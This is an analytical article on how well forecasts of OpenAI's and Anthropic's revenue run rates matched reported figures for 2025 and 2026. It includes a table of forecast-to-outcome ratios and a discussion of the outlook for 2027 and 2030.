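Anthropic had also beaten its plan in 2025. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, give its "base case" for that year as $2 billion, and it recognised about $4.6 billion. A company might choose a base case it is fairly sure of beating, but ordinary caution does not explain a goal that was too low by a factor of almost four.

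OpenAI's most recent target, by contrast, looks too high. In October 2026, it told investors that it expected a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, up from about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎*. That required 40% growth in three months, equivalent to 3.8-fold a year. Its run rate then stayed flat through October and November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026) notes that the year-end result isn't known yet, but OpenAI would have to grow 40% in December alone to reach the target.

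OpenAI had reason to be optimistic, because its run rate had just grown more than 70% in a quarter. It also had reason to sound optimistic, because it was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and technology shares had fallen on reports that its revenue was lower than some investors thought.

The target was more likely net than gross, because on a gross basis OpenAI was already near $70 billion in September. FutureSearch points out that OpenAI never specified the accounting method, and the miss might seem smaller if the target was gross. FutureSearch itself expected OpenAI to end the year at $63–68 billion, which now looks too high as well.

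### What forecasting surveys expected

In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion. The OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024, and the labs' true run rate at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, still well short of the outcome, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

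Half of the respondents expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and their median forecasts for AI test scores were mostly about right. But they misjudged how much money AI of that quality would make.

Smaller groups made similar forecasts. Seven people answered Metaculus' question on the *sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024), and their median forecast was $15.7 billion. Forecasters from a Harvard student group gave a median of $18.2 billion on the same question in February 2025. The outcome was above both groups' upper quartiles, the levels they thought revenue had only a 25% chance of exceeding.

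The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted revenue of $17 billion in the AI Digest survey. Cotra then forecast $110 billion for the same three labs at the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone are already at about $131 billion. Cotra described the forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion, which the two labs will reach by the end of the year if Anthropic keeps adding $10 billion a month.

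The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a round of questions put to a panel of experts. The questions covered company valuations and hiring, which are poor substitutes for revenue.

### Which curve did better

The next table compares run-rate forecasts with the latest figures. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

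| Run rate | Forecast made | Yearly growth assumed | Forecast | Latest figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, three labs, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 3.4-fold | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| AI 2027, leading lab, end of 2025 | April 2025 | about 3-fold | $18 billion | $20 billion | 1.1 |
| Dean, leading lab, end of 2026 | April 2025 | about 3-fold | $50 billion | $81 billion (October) | 1.6 |
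| Cotra, three labs, end of 2026 | About January 2026 | 3.6-fold | $110 billion | $131 billion (two labs) | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI, August 2026 | February 2026 | 3.4-fold | $43 billion | over $40 billion | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic, August 2026 | February 2026 | 10-fold | $43 billion | $65 billion (July) | 1.5 |
| AI Futures Project, Anthropic, October 2026 | August 2026 | 5- to 7-fold | $97–106 billion | $81 billion | 0.8 |
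| OpenAI's target, end of 2026 | October 2026 | 3.8-fold | $70 billion | $50 billion (November) | 0.7 |

The AI Futures Project published only a growth rate for Anthropic. The forecast in the table applies that rate to the $65 billion reported for the end of July.

For Anthropic, projections that assumed constant growth have been far more accurate than those that assumed slowing growth. Even a projection of tenfold growth was too low for most of 2026, and the company's own plan, which had growth slowing to about threefold, was far lower still. Larsen's extrapolation of $100 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out almost exactly right. Since July, however, Anthropic has grown more slowly than even the 5- to 7-fold rate that the AI Futures Project assumed.

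Projecting constant growth was also more accurate for OpenAI, though by a smaller margin. The company was still on its 3.4-fold trend as recently as September, and forecasts that expected it to slow sooner were too low. A separate FutureSearch forecast from May 2025 put OpenAI's run rate at $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% interval of $11–70 billion, which required revenue to roughly double each year from about $8 billion. OpenAI passed $39 billion about a year early. If its run rate stays flat into 2027, though, the 3.4-fold trend will soon be much too high.

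A projection that the two labs' combined revenue would triple each year was too low in both 2025 and 2026, and a projection of slowing growth starting at the end of 2024 was even lower. But counting the low forecasts overstates the evidence for constant growth, because many were too low for the same reason, the boom in Anthropic's coding agents. If Anthropic's revenue had grown fourfold in 2026, the top of its planned range, the two labs' combined revenue would now be about $86 billion, slightly below the $90 billion that tripling from $30 billion gives.

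The two forecasts that were clearly too high both came after a surge in revenue. These are only two cases, each covering two or three months, but they show how a forecaster can go wrong by raising a forecast to correct for past caution just as growth slows.

### Forecasts for 2027

Alongside AI 2027, FutureSearch (2025) described how the leading lab could reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027. This was a plausible path within the scenario, and FutureSearch's actual forecast for OpenAI was $39 billion. Mid-2027 has not yet arrived, but Anthropic will reach $100 billion around the end of 2026 if it keeps adding $10 billion a month. OpenAI would have to double its run rate in seven months.

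Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has hinted that the company's revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). If OpenAI began 2027 with an annual run rate of $50 billion, that rate would have to grow about 3.5-fold over the year for the company to take in $100 billion.

Dean's forecast of $140 billion in yearly revenue for the leading lab in 2027 looks much easier to meet. If Anthropic starts the year at a run rate of $100 billion, that run rate needs to grow only 1.9-fold during the year. The forecast assumed growth of about threefold, but it could come true even if growth slowed to less than twofold, because the lab would have started the year so far ahead.

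### Why early success says little about 2030

Extrapolating a growth rate often works for a year before it fails. Nvidia's revenue grew 126% in the fiscal year to January 2024. A forecaster who assumed another two years of 126% growth would have overestimated revenue by 6% in the first year and 44% in the second.

The labs' two curves are even harder to tell apart early on, because they separate only in 2028 and differ by a factor of just 1.5 at the end of that year. That gap is barely larger than the typical error of the run-rate forecasts in the table above, which was a factor of about 1.4, mostly over periods of less than two years.

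Suppose a forecaster considers the two curves equally likely, and combined revenue at the end of 2028 exactly matches the constant-tripling curve. If forecasting errors are about as large as they have been so far, the forecaster should then be only about 65% confident in constant tripling. An exact match at the end of 2029, when the curves differ by a factor of three, would justify about 99% confidence, but only one year of the projection would then be left.
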